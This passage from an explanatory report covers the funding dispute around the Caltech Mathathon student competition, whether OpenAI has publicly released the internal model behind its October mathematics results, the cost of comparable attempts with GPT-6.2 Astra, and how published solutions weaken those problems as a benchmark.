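Such funding proved controversial at the Caltech Mathathon, the student competition that switched from open problems to new proofs of old theorems. According to Quanta Magazine, the students asked Anthropic for $1 million in computing credits, expecting an offer of around $50,000. Anthropic agreed to the full amount, and OpenAI pledged to match it. After the protest letter, OpenAI dropped its sponsorship, and Anthropic and the students later agreed to end their partnership. A nonprofit led by Terence Tao and the trading firm XTX Markets then provided money and practical support.

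Tao and the Caltech professor Sergei Gukov had brought the organizers and their critics together. Mayla Ward, a graduate student who had signed the letter, came up with the new format. About 2,000 people signed the letter, and about as many applied to take part or judge. The organizers planned to hold the event in mid-November. Participants were to practise finding shorter or clearer arguments for old theorems proved by human mathematicians, the same skill that the October release now requires.

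### Whether the internal model is public

OpenAI does not appear to have released the internal model by early December 2026, at least not under a name it has linked to the October results. On 6 October it wrote that it was working to release the model responsibly, but it gave no date.

The most likely candidate is GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI released on 17 November together with a cheaper model, GPT-6.2 Sol. The timing would fit, since the release came almost three months after the internal model's training began. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* describes Astra as a "new frontier model for your hardest projects". The announcement has sections on professional documents, computer use, coding and cybersecurity, but none on mathematics. OpenAI would probably have advertised it if Astra were the model that proved the Unique Games Conjecture.

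*OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol AI models* (Rojas, 2026) treats GPT-6 Astra as the predecessor of GPT-6.2 Astra and reports that the newer model scored 5.2 points higher on a test of professional tasks, at less than a third of the cost. These figures do not establish whether OpenAI has released the internal model, because a company can release a smaller or cheaper version that might share the internal model's training without matching its ability in mathematics.

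GPT-6.2 Astra costs $40 per million output tokens. Leech and colleagues estimate that a typical October result took between 1 and 20 million tokens. An attempt of that length would cost between $40 and $800 if all the tokens were output. Many mathematicians could afford to try this on a problem of their own, though the public model may be less capable than the internal one.

The problems that the internal model solved are already harder to use as a test of new models, because the solutions have been online since 6 October. A new model could have seen them in training or could look them up. The roughly 3,600 problems without a published result would make a better test, but OpenAI would first have to publish the list.
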